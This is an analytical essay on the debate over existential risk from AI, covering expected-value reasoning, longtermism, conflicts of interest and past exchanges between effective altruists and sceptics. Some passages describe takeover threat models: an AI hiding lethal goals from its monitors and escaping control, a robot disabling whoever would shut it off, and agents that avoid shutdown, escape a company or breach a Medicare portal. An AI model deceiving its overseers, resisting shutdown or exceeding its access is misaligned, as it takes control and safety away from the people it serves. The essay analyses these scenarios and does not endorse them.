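Effective altruists usually compare options by expected value, which is the size of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability. About eight billion people are alive, so a 1% chance of killing them all amounts to 80 million expected deaths, roughly the death toll of the Second World War. People can find that number alarming without caring about future generations.

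But no available measure would remove the whole risk. Suppose a $10 billion programme of safety research and monitoring would remove a hundredth of it, so that a 1% risk fell to 0.99%. Over a range of 0.001% to 30%, the results are:

| Risk of killing everyone | Expected deaths | Lives the programme saves, on average | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 80,000 | 800 | $12.5 million |
| 1% | 80 million | 800,000 | $12,500 |
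| 30% | 2.4 billion | 24 million | about $420 |

US regulators value a life at about $13 million when judging safety rules. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, estimates that the best malaria charities save a life for around $5,000. At a 1% risk, the programme would therefore be excellent value by the regulators' standard, but an effective altruist would consider mosquito nets a better purchase.

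The same calculation can show how high the risk must be to justify the programme. The programme would meet the regulator's standard if the risk were above about 0.001%, and it would beat the malaria charities if the risk were above 2.5%. A government that valued everyone's life at the regulator's rate and still refused to fund the programme would be acting as if the risk were below one in 100,000, or as if the programme would achieve much less than its supporters hoped, even if no official had ever written down a probability. Judging whether the risk is above a threshold is also easier than choosing between 3% and 12%.

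People who are unsure which end of the range is right can still end up with a high overall estimate, even if they strongly favor the low end. Someone who gives 90% weight to the 0.001% estimate and 10% weight to the 30% estimate should put the overall risk at about 3%, almost all of it from the higher estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that this kind of reasoning could repeat Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite reward justifies believing in God. The comparison is fair when a tiny probability is multiplied by an astronomical loss, but less fair at 3%, since people routinely insure their houses against much smaller risks. Critics would do better to question the 10% weight, which is also a guess.

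They fear that even a 1% estimate would seem to justify stopping AI development, but it wouldn't necessarily do so, because stopping could also lead to deaths. Suppose a one-year pause delayed medical advances that would have prevented a tenth of the world's roughly 60 million annual deaths, so that six million more people died. If the pause removed a hundredth of the risk of a catastrophe that would kill all eight billion people, it would be expected to save more than six million lives only if the risk were above 7.5%. A measure might also backfire. If it had a 60% chance of cutting the risk by a hundredth and a 40% chance of raising it by the same amount, its expected benefit would be four-fifths smaller than if it were certain to work.

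Two people who agree on the probability of catastrophe can still disagree about a pause. Harford describes a mainframe manufacturer that carefully forecast world demand for computing power without thinking seriously about whether mainframes or laptops would supply it. Similarly, a government that puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% still doesn't know whether to restrict chips, strengthen its defences against engineered diseases or pay for alignment research.

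### Counting future people

Longtermists think improving the distant future is one of the most important things people can do today. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill argues that future people matter morally, that there could be enormous numbers of them, and that we can affect how their lives go. In *The Precipice*, Ord emphasizes that an existential catastrophe would destroy this whole future as well as harm the people alive at the time.

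Bostrom quantified the idea in a 2013 paper, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. If Earth supports a billion people at a time for another billion years, there will be about 10^16 more lives of normal length. Cutting the risk of losing them by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth 10^−8 × 10^16, or 100 million lives. Bostrom's larger estimates, which include space settlement and digital minds, are much higher.

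Thorstad thinks such calculations contain serious mistakes. One, which he discusses in *Three Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk*, is to confuse the risk over humanity's whole future with the risk in the next century. Bostrom's result requires raising humanity's chance of lasting a billion years by one in 100 million. For humanity to have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting that long, the average risk of extinction has to be below about two in a million per century. Ord's estimate for the next century alone is one in six. Thorstad also objects that the calculations assume a population near the most Earth can support, although birth rates have fallen in most of the world and the population may shrink.

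In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), he argues that pessimism about risk undermines the longtermist case. Suppose that each century humanity survives has the same value *v*, and that each brings the same risk of extinction *r*. If humanity survives this century, the expected value of this century and everything after it is:

v + (1 − r)v + (1 − r)²v + … = v ÷ r

Removing one percentage point of this century's risk is therefore worth 0.01 × v ÷ r. If the risk is one in 1,000 per century, that equals ten centuries of human life. If the risk is one in six, it equals only 0.06 of a century, because something else will probably destroy humanity before long anyway. Removing all of this century's risk is worth r × v ÷ r, or one century, however large the risk is.

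If a century contains ten billion lives, even 0.06 of a century is worth 600 million lives. That is about seven times the 80 million that one percentage point is worth when only people alive today count, but it is far below the figures that make every other cause look trivial.

Ord answers that the present danger is temporary. If people survive the next few centuries and learn to control their most dangerous technologies, the risk could fall almost to zero and stay there, which would restore the enormous numbers. Thorstad accepts that this would follow but doubts that the risk will fall so far or so soon. Some effective altruists expect well-aligned superintelligence to lower the risk that much. Their case for giving AI safety astronomical value then depends on great optimism about what happens after people solve the alignment problem.

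A person who thinks that people who never come into existence lose nothing can ignore this whole argument. The table above would not change.

### Whether extinction crowds out present harms

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Emily Bender, a linguist, wrote an influential 2021 paper with colleagues about the harms of large language models. Émile Torres is a philosopher and former longtermist. All three argue that focusing on extinction draws attention away from people AI is already hurting, for example through biased decisions, surveillance and badly paid data work. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), Gebru and Torres trace the pursuit of AGI to a group of movements that includes EA and longtermism, and connect these movements to 20th-century eugenics. They also object to AGI as an engineering project because, they argue, nobody can properly test a system that is supposed to do everything.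 They want developers to build systems for specific purposes instead.

The historical part of this argument can help explain why people hold a belief, but it can't show that the belief is false. The engineering part is stronger, and many effective altruists would agree with it.

*Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* summarizes the complaint about resources. Researchers who study present harms have struggled for attention and funding, and some lost their jobs for raising such problems. Meanwhile, people worried about extinction gained influence in governments and recruited on campuses. Some people in this second group deny that there is an imbalance. Korman similarly complains that fear of superintelligence leads people to neglect computer security, and gives the example of an OpenAI agent's breach of a Medicare portal.

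The best evidence on public attention suggests that warnings about catastrophe don't distract people from AI's present harms. *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms*, by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025), reports three experiments with 10,800 participants in the US and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about its present harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which remained the larger concern.

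That is good evidence about what readers worry about immediately after seeing a headline, but much weaker evidence about lawmakers, who have a limited number of days for hearings, or foundations, which can spend a dollar only once. If effective altruists had not funded AI safety, though, they might well have spent the money on mosquito nets or campaigns against factory farming rather than research on biased algorithms. A study of grants and legislation since 2023 could test whether work on present harms lost funding or lawmakers' time as concern about extinction grew.

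### Money and motives

Critics outside EA often say that companies warn of extinction to sell their products. In *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, Wennerberg (2026) reports that the technology critic Paris Marx regards apocalyptic scenarios as science fiction that exaggerates what the products can do and plays down ordinary harms. Wennerberg doesn't try to judge the predictions, but thinks the safety researchers are sincere. In *The death of humanity*, Messer (2026) goes further than Marx and claims that everyone who tells the extinction story is selling something.

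Alexander distinguishes three versions of the charge: that companies want to make AI sound powerful, that they want to distract people from present harms, and that they want regulations only large firms can meet. He rejects all three. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, discussed the danger of superintelligence with Yudkowsky in 2013, before Anthropic or OpenAI existed and before he had a job in technology. Others have given warnings against their own financial interests. Kokotajlo refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left OpenAI, though he risked losing $2 million in shares. Jacob Coxon, who quit Anthropic in September 2026 and accused it of gambling with people's lives, probably gave up millions.

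This is strong evidence that the companies did not invent the fear and that many people who express it mean it. But *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* points out that talk of extinction can still help the companies recruit, attract investment and influence regulation, even when the speaker is an academic who doesn't intend this. Amodei could have been sincere in 2013 and still run a company that benefits from the warning today.

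Some people who want AI development to stop make a different charge. In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, Connor Williams (2026) argues that the movement has grown too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future to AI. The movement does have ties to these companies. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Open Philanthropy's co-founder, Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, and its main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. Anthropic's shares began trading on the day Williams's article appeared, and the company was worth roughly $1.75 trillion by that evening, according to the Associated Press (*Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, November 2026).

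A stake in Anthropic gives a person a reason to believe that a careful company should keep building AI and that a pause would be a mistake, but no obvious reason to believe that AI will kill everyone. Connor Williams's charge therefore matters most when effective altruists with such ties advise on pauses or on how far to trust Anthropic.

People who attack the safety movement have interests too. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) sorts more than 10,000 tweets into nine lines of attack, such as calling EA a "doomer cult". All nine spiked after Coxon's resignation. Many of the busiest accounts had ties to the White House, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz or political groups that the industry supports. The White House reposted a Pentagon account's call for "Americanism, not effective altruism". Johnston selected accounts because they were spreading these attacks,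 so the study can't show what share of all critics have such ties, and some of the busiest accounts had none that Johnston knew of. Johnston also acknowledges that many safety groups are well funded. LeCun, one of the scientists who reject the danger, has a company worth about $3 billion.

A conflict of interest makes a person's word weaker evidence. Suppose an expert with nothing to gain would warn the public 80% of the time if a danger were real and 20% of the time if it weren't. Hearing the warning should multiply a listener's odds that the danger is real by four. If an expert with money at stake would give the warning 90% of the time if the danger were real and 75% of the time if it weren't, the warning should multiply the odds by only 1.2. The second warning is almost no evidence that the danger is real, but it is not evidence that the danger is imaginary.

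Some personal attacks don't even reveal a conflict of interest. Alexander accused Pinker of promoting claims that people fear AI because they are male, or that they can't be trusted because their lifestyles are unconventional. Pinker replied that criticizing an idea is different from criticizing a person, and that he had never insulted Alexander. Both agree that such remarks can't settle the question.

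An argument that people can check doesn't depend on who makes it. Carlsmith joined Anthropic in 2025, but anyone can examine the six premises he published in 2021 and replace his probabilities with their own. Motives matter much more when outsiders can't check the evidence, as with METR's redacted findings about Anthropic. A company that wants people to believe its account of its own models, whether reassuring or alarming, should let independent researchers see the evidence and publish what they find.

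## What earlier exchanges between the two sides achieved

People from the two sides have argued directly since at least 2008, on blogs, on Facebook, on a stage in Toronto, and in a forecasting project that took some participants 80 hours or more. Very few changed their minds about the danger. But some of the exchanges, mostly ones that were not debates, clarified what the participants disagreed about.

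### Four exchanges from 2008 to 2023

In November and December 2008, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued at length about the intelligence explosion on Overcoming Bias, their shared blog. Yudkowsky thought a single AI project could improve itself so quickly that it would overpower everyone else. Hanson expected many firms to advance together, because they would copy and buy one another's discoveries, and thought that simulated human brains would probably come before other machines of human ability. They debated again in person in 2011 at Jane Street, a trading firm. By Hanson's account, the audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 beforehand and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards. About 20 fewer people voted the second time, so the swing may only reflect who stayed to vote. Neither man changed his view. Events have since supported Hanson on one point and Yudkowsky on another. Several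 companies have stayed close together at the front, as Hanson expected, but none of them got there by simulating a brain.

The 2019 exchange began when LeCun and Zador argued in an article that machines would have no desire to dominate. Russell, Bengio and others debated this with them in a long Facebook thread. Russell presented a small mathematical model of a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. The robot does best by disabling anyone who might switch it off, and it needs no instinct or emotion to do so. LeCun replied that only a very foolish designer would give a powerful machine such an objective without safeguards, and that people could build a second machine to stop the first. Nobody conceded, but the debate moved from whether machines would want power to whether designers could specify safe objectives, a question engineers can work on.

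That progress didn't carry over to the next exchange. The essays Pinker and Aaronson published on Aaronson's blog in 2022 were mostly about whether superintelligence is a coherent idea, and neither man changed his position. Commenters on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling*, an Alignment Forum post about the exchange, objected to Pinker's remark about a tool developing an "alpha-male lust for domination". Pinker had raised this theme before, and the introduction to his *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* quotes him as saying that AI dystopias "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". Russell's model included no such psychology. One commenter was saddened that Pinker had debated the subject for years without showing any familiarity with instrumental convergence or corrigibility (a machine's willingness to let people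 correct it). Another thought he might never have come across these ideas, since good introductions were scarce.

In June 2023 the Munk Debates, a Canadian series, held a debate on the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat. Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued for it, and LeCun and Mitchell argued against it. Audience support for the motion fell from 67% to about 64%, which made LeCun and Mitchell the winners under the debate's rules.

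Byrnes, the safety researcher who expects LLMs to level off, afterwards listed five ways in which the speakers had talked past each other:

1. They treated the work of making AI safe differently. LeCun said engineers would solve the problem, while the other side said there was a problem to solve. Both can be true, just as two passengers can agree that a car will crash unless the driver turns, though only one of them is worried.
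2. They drifted from whether dangerous AI is possible to how soon it will come, or to whether LLMs will lead to it.
3. They made remarks that set a mood without supporting either conclusion.
4. They drifted to what governments should do.
5. They drifted to whether other problems deserve more attention.

A yes-or-no vote doesn't record voters' reasons. Someone could vote against the motion because they think the danger is imaginary or 50 years away, or because they expect engineers to deal with it.

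### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

The Forecasting Research Institute was already trying a slower method, an "adversarial collaboration" in which opponents investigate their disagreement together. Its 2022 tournament had failed to bring experts and superforecasters closer to agreement, and readers, including Alexander, suggested that many participants had hardly encountered the arguments before and had too little time to absorb them. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the follow-up in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

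The organisers recruited 22 people who disagreed strongly about the risk from AI. The sceptical group had nine superforecasters and two domain experts, and the concerned group had 11 domain experts. Open Philanthropy paid for the project, and people there and in the wider EA community had recommended the experts in the concerned group. For eight weeks in April and May 2023, the participants read background material, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls.

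| Median | Sceptical group | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of work | 80 | 31 |
| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance of AI that beats people in over 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Chance of at least one of several severe harms from AI in the next 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
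| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

At the end, the concerned group's estimate was still more than 160 times the sceptics'. The estimates had moved only slightly, and little of that movement came from persuasion. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to increased attention to AI risk from politicians and the public after the release of GPT-4. Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the remaining gap.

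Part of the gap comes from the definition of "existential catastrophe", which covered only extinction, or a collapse that kept world output below $1 trillion a year or the population below one million for at least a million years. Carlsmith's scenario, in which people permanently lose control, would not count if they lived on in comfort. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project thought extinction about five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes in general, and found the focus on extinction confusing. The table's broader list of severe harms included halving the population and very low human well-being, and the two groups nearly agreed on how likely such harms were over 1,000 years.

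The participants also looked for cruxes, questions that time would answer by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates most. The best question for narrowing the disagreement was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments but said they would respond to a demonstration. The concerned group would be somewhat reassured if years of progress passed without one. Rosenberg and colleagues still expected the answer to shrink the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

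There is a mathematical reason to expect something like this. If people's forecasts are consistent, their estimate today is the average of the estimates they would hold after learning the answer, weighted by how likely each answer is. Suppose one person puts the risk at 20% and another at 1%, and both think METR has a 25% chance of making the finding. If it does, they would move to 32% and 3.1%. If it doesn't, they would move to 16% and 0.3%. The gap would then be 28.9 points or 15.7 points, and its average is:

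0.25 × 28.9 + 0.75 × 15.7 = 19 points

The two sides ended with the same gap they began with. Two people can expect the answer to a question to bring them closer only if they predict different answers. In the 2022 tournament, the experts and superforecasters often agreed about AI's near future and disagreed mostly about what would follow from it.

The two groups also had different cruxes. The concerned group's best cruxes were about alignment research, and the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of harmful power-seeking. AI's near-term economic effects and many of the usual capability milestones were not strong cruxes for either group, though they take up much of the public argument. A highly informative question for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because people expect trusted peers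 to change their minds only in response to surprising evidence.

They found a difference in outlook behind the forecasts. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what happened to mammoths and other large animals when a more intelligent species arrived. The groups also disagreed about how far to trust an argument with many theoretical steps. No event before 2030 will settle that disagreement, but events can still test what the sceptics said about themselves. The attack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 was a real-world demonstration of a related kind, although the agents mostly didn't try to keep themselves running. The institute could ask the same people again to find out whether any of them had changed their minds.

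The sceptics took even small risks seriously. One said they considered a 1% risk high. Another thought that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity called for the same policies as a 25% chance. The difference between 1% and 25% may therefore matter less to a government than to the people debating it.

Superforecasters made up most of the sceptical side, so the study can't show how LeCun or Pinker would respond to 80 hours of the same treatment.

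### The joint article of 2025

In July 2025 Kapoor, Thomas Larsen of the *AI 2027* team and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the next few years of AI, but found none. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, hosted the workshop. Carlini then drafted an article about what the two camps had in common, and Kapoor, Narayanan, Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland revised it with him until everyone thought it represented their views. *Asterisk* published it that November.

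It has 11 points of agreement. Three of them are recommendations on which the group recorded no real dispute. Developers should be open about their safety measures and accept independent audits, governments should build enough expertise to follow the technology, and the spread of AI through the economy is generally good. On the other eight, the agreement came with something left open:

| Subject | What they agreed on | What they left open |
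|---|---|---|
| AI before strong AGI | It is a normal technology | How long that period will last |
| Strong AGI within a decade | It would not be normal at all | Whether a laboratory can build it without slow feedback from the real world |
| Benchmarks | AI may beat experts on most existing ones by 2027 or 2028 | How much that reveals about real jobs |
| Everyday tasks | At the end of 2029, AI may still be unable to book a flight reliably | Whether the remaining flaws will take about five to ten years to fix or much longer |
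| Importance | AI will matter at least as much as the internet | How far beyond that it will go |
| Alignment | It is unsolved, and people should treat every system as possibly misaligned | Whether other controls would hold against strong AGI |
| Critical systems | Today's AI should not control nuclear weapons, companies or government decisions | Whether people could hand over such decisions later, after much better safety tests |
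| A secret intelligence explosion | It would be dangerous, and governments should watch for it | Whether self-improving AI would produce an explosion at all |

The exchanges showed that the two sides disagree much less than their original essays suggested. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that strong AGI within ten years would mean their framework had failed. Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland accept that high benchmark scores overstate what AI can do at work, and dispute only by how much. The two sides still differ widely on timing. Kapoor and Narayanan expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years.

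Some of the forecasts that the two sides agreed on are now in doubt. Carlini and the others expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. If mathematics counts as science, AI agents proved this wrong within ten months by solving a Millennium Prize problem. The group also agreed that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, though the *AI 2027* members accepted this "only barely". That team's November 2026 forecasts were much more aggressive, so at least some of its members no longer hold the shared view.

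One reader asked what evidence in the next two or three years would most change each side's mind. The article doesn't list any, though its contributors promised to keep working on measurements that could distinguish the two futures. The closest it comes to an answer is a footnote quoting Kapoor and Narayanan, who say they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. METR's study of Anthropic is now directly relevant to that condition.

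### The Pinker–Alexander letters

The exchange between Pinker and Alexander began as a quarrel on 20 September 2026, when Alexander wrote on X that Pinker had done enough calling people paranoid, and offered to debate him in public "anywhere, anytime". Pinker declined in his open letter six days later. He wrote that debates with an audience vote are "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool", because they reward clever put-downs and the result depends on who is in the audience. He thought that if Alexander liked bets, they should bet on predictions that people can check. The votes at Jane Street and in Toronto support his view of such debates, because neither result revealed much about AI.

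Pinker then summarized his case, starting with his objection to treating intelligence as a quantity and his point that knowledge depends on experiments.

Alexander replied on 6 October with an open letter of about 10,000 words that answered Pinker's arguments in order. He responded to the first by repeating that each model is more intelligent than the last in the ordinary sense of the word, and said his case requires nothing "more complicated or philosophically dubious than this". That is a fair answer to the complaint about quantity, but it doesn't address the point about experiments.

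Alexander agreed that live debates are bad for finding the truth, and joked that he had proposed one because challenging Pinker to a duel was illegal. But he also called Pinker's public writing on AI "dishonorable", and said it would be satisfying to read Pinker's sentences aloud to him and ask "Really?" after each one.

Pinker's answer, published on 23 November, runs to about 50 pages. Pinker borrowed the question and put it to *AI 2027*, whose darker ending has an AI release a dozen biological weapons in 2030 and send drones after the survivors. 网易's *AI真的会毁灭人类吗？* (2026), an edited Chinese translation of the essay, gives the core of his argument as a chain of six events:

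1. A superhuman AI appears that can invent something like self-spreading, deadly nanobacteria.
2. It adopts the goal, or the subgoal, of killing every human being.
3. It hides this from the engineers who build, test and monitor it, and escapes their control.
4. It obtains the physical means to kill more than eight billion people, including those on remote islands and in submarines and bunkers.
5. It overcomes governments, armies, health services, defensive AI systems and everyone else who wants to live.
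6. It carries out the whole plan successfully in a world full of accidents.

Each of the six events would need a probability of about 82% for their combined probability to reach 30%, near the upper end of Alexander's estimates (0.82^6 ≈ 0.30). Pinker thinks nobody has grounds to be that confident about all six.

This is much better than calling the scenarios "preposterous", because Alexander can now say which steps he would rate higher and why. But it has the same weakness as Carlsmith's multiplication, because the steps depend on one another. An AI that could invent the weapon in the first step and fool its makers in the third would have a better chance at the last three than an ordinary attacker. Someone who gave the first three steps 70% each, and the last three 95% each once those had happened, would arrive at 29%. That person needs to be very confident only that people could not stop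 a superintelligence that had already escaped.

Pinker also added two unnecessary conditions to the chain. His first step includes a particular kind of weapon, taken from one of Yudkowsky's stories, but a machine might find another. He also requires everyone to die, whereas one of the scenarios he collects, by Joshua Clymer, leaves 3% of people alive, or about 240 million. That outcome would not meet Pinker's requirement, and it would meet the collaboration's definition of existential catastrophe only if the survivors' world then collapsed, but most people would still find it alarming.

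Still, he doubts the fourth and fifth steps most, and they match two of the main sources of disagreement that Rosenberg and colleagues identified three years earlier: whether killing everyone would remain difficult for an advanced AI, and how well society would respond to the danger. Pinker and Alexander spent much of the autumn discussing the meaning of intelligence before they reached these two questions.

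According to Robbins, whose account of the letters is a satire in the voice of Ayn Rand, Pinker thinks people are protected because they supply the chips and electricity that AI depends on, while Alexander expects people to hand over that control themselves. Neither claim depends on what intelligence is, and researchers can gather evidence on the second by observing how much control companies already give to AI agents. Pinker and Alexander also disagreed about whether machines can suffer. Alexander pointed to a "pain vector", a pattern inside a model that is associated with pain, and compared doubters to the surgeons who once operated on infants without anaesthetic. Pinker called concern for the suffering of machines "depraved".

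Robbins thinks Alexander and Pinker were closer on policy than they sounded. Both consider AI dangerous and want regulation, and neither wants a ban. Their agreement about a ban may not last, because Robbins reports that Alexander sees a permanent ban on minds smarter than ours as the alternative if alignment research falls short. Alexander wants limits on computing power, while Pinker prefers safeguards such as legal liability for harm.

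On 27 November Pinker discussed his case with the writer Michael Shermer. Shermer (2026) asks in the episode notes, *AI Doomsday Predictions Don’t Add Up*, whether greater intelligence brings a desire for power, the question LeCun and Russell had argued about in 2019. Alexander doesn't appear to have published a reply to Pinker's long essay since, and neither man has announced a change of view.

### Why some exchanges got further than others

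The two exchanges that did most to locate the disagreement were designed to do so. Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants to find questions that would change their own minds, and Carlini asked people to sign a description of their shared views. In the Munk debate, the speakers were trying to win votes. The purpose of an exchange seems to matter more than its medium. Hanson and Yudkowsky also wrote at length and with care, and they stated their positions well, but they did not agree on what would decide between them.

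Joint drafting also guards against caricature, since anyone caricatured in Carlini's article would have struck the passage out. In their letters, Alexander could treat Pinker's failed predictions as typical of scepticism in general, and Pinker could open with the most lurid scenarios he had found. Each choice was fair to a degree, but it gave the other man reason to resent it and spend his next reply on it. Robbins complained that the public had seen a frightened man and a calm man and learned little about what they disagreed on.

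After eight weeks, the forecasters were still almost as far apart as before, while Kapoor, Larsen and Carlini needed only two days to discover that they agreed about the near future. But the two groups had different members and different tasks, and people willing to write an article with opponents are probably easier to agree with than most. Nobody has put similar groups through different formats and compared the results, so the apparent benefits of a format may be due to the people who chose it.

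In all three of the longer exchanges, people who disagreed widely about the probability of catastrophe agreed much more about what to do. Some of the sceptical forecasters thought the risk warranted action even at their own low estimates. Kapoor and Kokotajlo both want audits and protection for whistleblowers, and Pinker and Alexander both want regulation. Researchers who think present methods lack something essential have taken part in fewer such exchanges. LeCun has debated the other side mostly on social media and on stage, where neither side had to write anything both could accept.

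## What a serious written exchange would need to include

A serious written exchange would need about six writers and an editor whom both sides trust. The writers would agree on definitions, answer each question separately and record in advance which results would change their minds. Research on structured disagreement supports most parts of this design, though nobody has tested them all together. The research also suggests that few of the writers would change their views, so the exchange would have to be useful to readers even if none did.

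### Why opponents should commit themselves in advance

Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist who won the 2002 Nobel Prize in economics, promoted "adversarial collaboration" after years of arguing with colleagues. In his lecture *Adversarial Collaboration*, he describes an early attempt with his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman. He designed experiments, and she agreed that a certain result would contradict her theory. When the result came out as he expected, she found a reason within minutes why it fitted her theory after all. When she designed a test of his theory, he did the same. He joked that an unwelcome result gives people 15 extra IQ points. Once people know a result, it is much easier for them to find a slightly different theory that explains it than it would have been to think of that theory beforehand.

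Before anyone knows the result of a test, each writer should record what they would conclude from either outcome. Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001) make this one of eight suggestions in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* They also advise opponents to accept in advance that the first study will be inconclusive, and to let each side propose one more study.

Kahneman expected people to go back on such commitments in good faith, but a written record lets readers see when they have. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, questioned 29 scholars from 13 of these projects. About a third reported a change of belief, and none said the results favoured their opponents.

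### Who should write and who should edit

The critics should include at least one machine-learning researcher, one cognitive scientist and one philosopher. LeCun, Pinker and Thorstad object to different steps of the argument, so answering one of them doesn't answer the other two. The effective altruists should also disagree among themselves, or critics who mean to answer the movement would again be answering Yudkowsky. One might expect AGI within three years and think a takeover likely, another might share MacAskill's view that other dangers matter as much, and a third might expect AGI around 2050.

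Curiosity and a willingness to learn are better qualifications for participants than fame. The scholars in the study by Isch and colleagues advised choosing opponents with these qualities and including junior researchers, who are less committed to existing theories. Isch and colleagues add that if a theory's main defender won't take part, a less prominent collaborator could. If LeCun declined, for example, someone else at AMI Labs could make much the same case.

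Kahneman and Ralph Hertwig needed a referee because both wanted to win and neither entirely trusted the other, so Barbara Mellers took the job. Kahneman didn't need one when he worked with friends. The three later proposed rules under which the referee records the predictions, controls the data, enforces length limits, and may publish with only one side if the other stops cooperating. Referees told Isch and colleagues that they had also paused heated meetings and negotiated with opponents in separate email threads.

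An editor for this exchange would need the same powers. Open Philanthropy funded the 2023 forecasting collaboration, so a suspicious critic can easily dismiss it. For this exchange, a funder from each side should pay half the cost, and the writers should disclose any shares they hold in AI companies.

### Definitions that people can check

Mellers and colleagues were arguing about a famous experiment in which participants read about Linda, a politically active philosophy graduate. Most judged it more likely that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than that she was a bank teller. This can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. But Hertwig suspected that in some versions of the experiment people misread "and". "We invited friends and colleagues" includes friends who are not colleagues, so "bank tellers and active feminists" might include feminists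 who are not bank tellers. The argument about human rationality now depended partly on how people understood "and", so the opponents had to test several wordings.

Arguments about AGI contain many such words. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which teaches reasoning techniques, advises people to define their terms before anything else. CFAR counts it as a success if the disagreement then disappears. These definitions would be a reasonable start:

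| Term | Possible definition | Confusion it would prevent |
|---|---|---|
| AGI | The LEAP survey's threshold: AI that beats 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost | Treating failure to clear a table as evidence about AI that does research |
| Present methods | A network that learns first from text and then by reinforcement learning, and whose parameters stay fixed in use | Arguing about whether agents count as "scaling" |
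| Intelligence explosion | Three years of AI progress, at the pace of 2025, within one year | Calling any speed-up an explosion |
| Catastrophe | Human extinction and permanent loss of human control, with a separate estimate for each | Comparing estimates of different events |

### Separate answers to separate questions

Each writer should then answer all five of the dispute's main questions, including those outside their own field. These range from whether present methods can reach AGI to how people should act under uncertainty. A cognitive scientist who thinks AGI is 50 years away should still estimate how likely it would be to seek power. Otherwise readers can't tell whether the scientist thinks the danger is unlikely or only distant.

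Each answer needs a probability and a reason. *The rationale shaped hole at the heart of forecasting*, an EA Forum post, argues that forecasters' reasons are often worth more than their final numbers. Two people might each put the risk at 5%, one because alignment looks easy and the other because AGI looks far off, so different news would change their minds.

The fifth question will be the hardest to handle this way. Heterodox Academy's *The Adversarial Collaboration Method for Research and Scholarship* warns that the method works less well for disputes about values, unless the opponents can find factual claims within them. Whether to pause AI development is partly a matter of values, but the writers could forecast how much of a one-year American lead Chinese companies would make up during a pause, which is a question of fact.

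### Stating the other side's case

Kahneman complained that critics often caricature a theory, refute its weakest argument and then claim to have refuted the whole theory. To prevent this, each writer should have to state an opponent's case to the opponent's satisfaction before criticizing it.

The 2023 collaboration came close to this, because each group could summarize the other's arguments well. But Rosenberg and colleagues did not directly ask participants during the project whether the other group had understood them, and some volunteered that it had not. The editor should therefore have each person approve the summary of their view in writing. Each person should also name their strongest argument, and the reply should have to answer it.

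The economist Bryan Caplan has proposed a harder version, the "ideological Turing test". People write as if they held their opponents' view, and judges try to tell them apart from people who actually hold it. An effective altruist who could pass as a follower of LeCun would probably understand LeCun's view well enough to criticize it.

### Choosing cruxes by number

CFAR also developed a technique called double crux. Two people who disagree about one claim look for a second claim that they also disagree about, where either person would change their mind about the first if they changed their mind about the second. LessWrong's *Double Crux* gives the example of two people who disagree about whether a lake is safe for swimming because only one of them believes it contains crocodiles. CFAR advises people to list their cruxes separately before comparing them.

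Hardly anything about AI is as decisive as a crocodile, so the writers need a way to compare partial cruxes. Suppose that an event C has probability *c*, and that a person would put the risk of catastrophe at P1 if C happened and P0 if it didn't. Their estimate today should be:

P = c × P1 + (1 − c) × P0

If C happens, the estimate moves by (1 − c) × |P1 − P0|. If it doesn't, the estimate moves by c × |P1 − P0|. Weighting each movement by its probability gives the expected shift:

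Expected shift = 2c(1 − c) × |P1 − P0|

A good crux makes a large difference to the risk and has an uncertain answer. An event with a 1% chance is a poor crux even if it would be terrifying, because people will probably learn nothing from waiting for it.

Let C be the event that AI agents escape a company's control before 2029 and keep themselves running for a month. An imaginary concerned writer and an imaginary sceptic might give these figures:

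| | Concerned writer | Sceptic | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of C | 30% | 5% | |
| Risk of catastrophe if C happens | 40% | 4% | 36 points |
| Risk if C doesn't happen | 10% | 0.1% | 9.9 points |
| Risk today | 19% | 0.3% | 18.7 points |
| Expected shift | 12.6 points | 0.37 points | |

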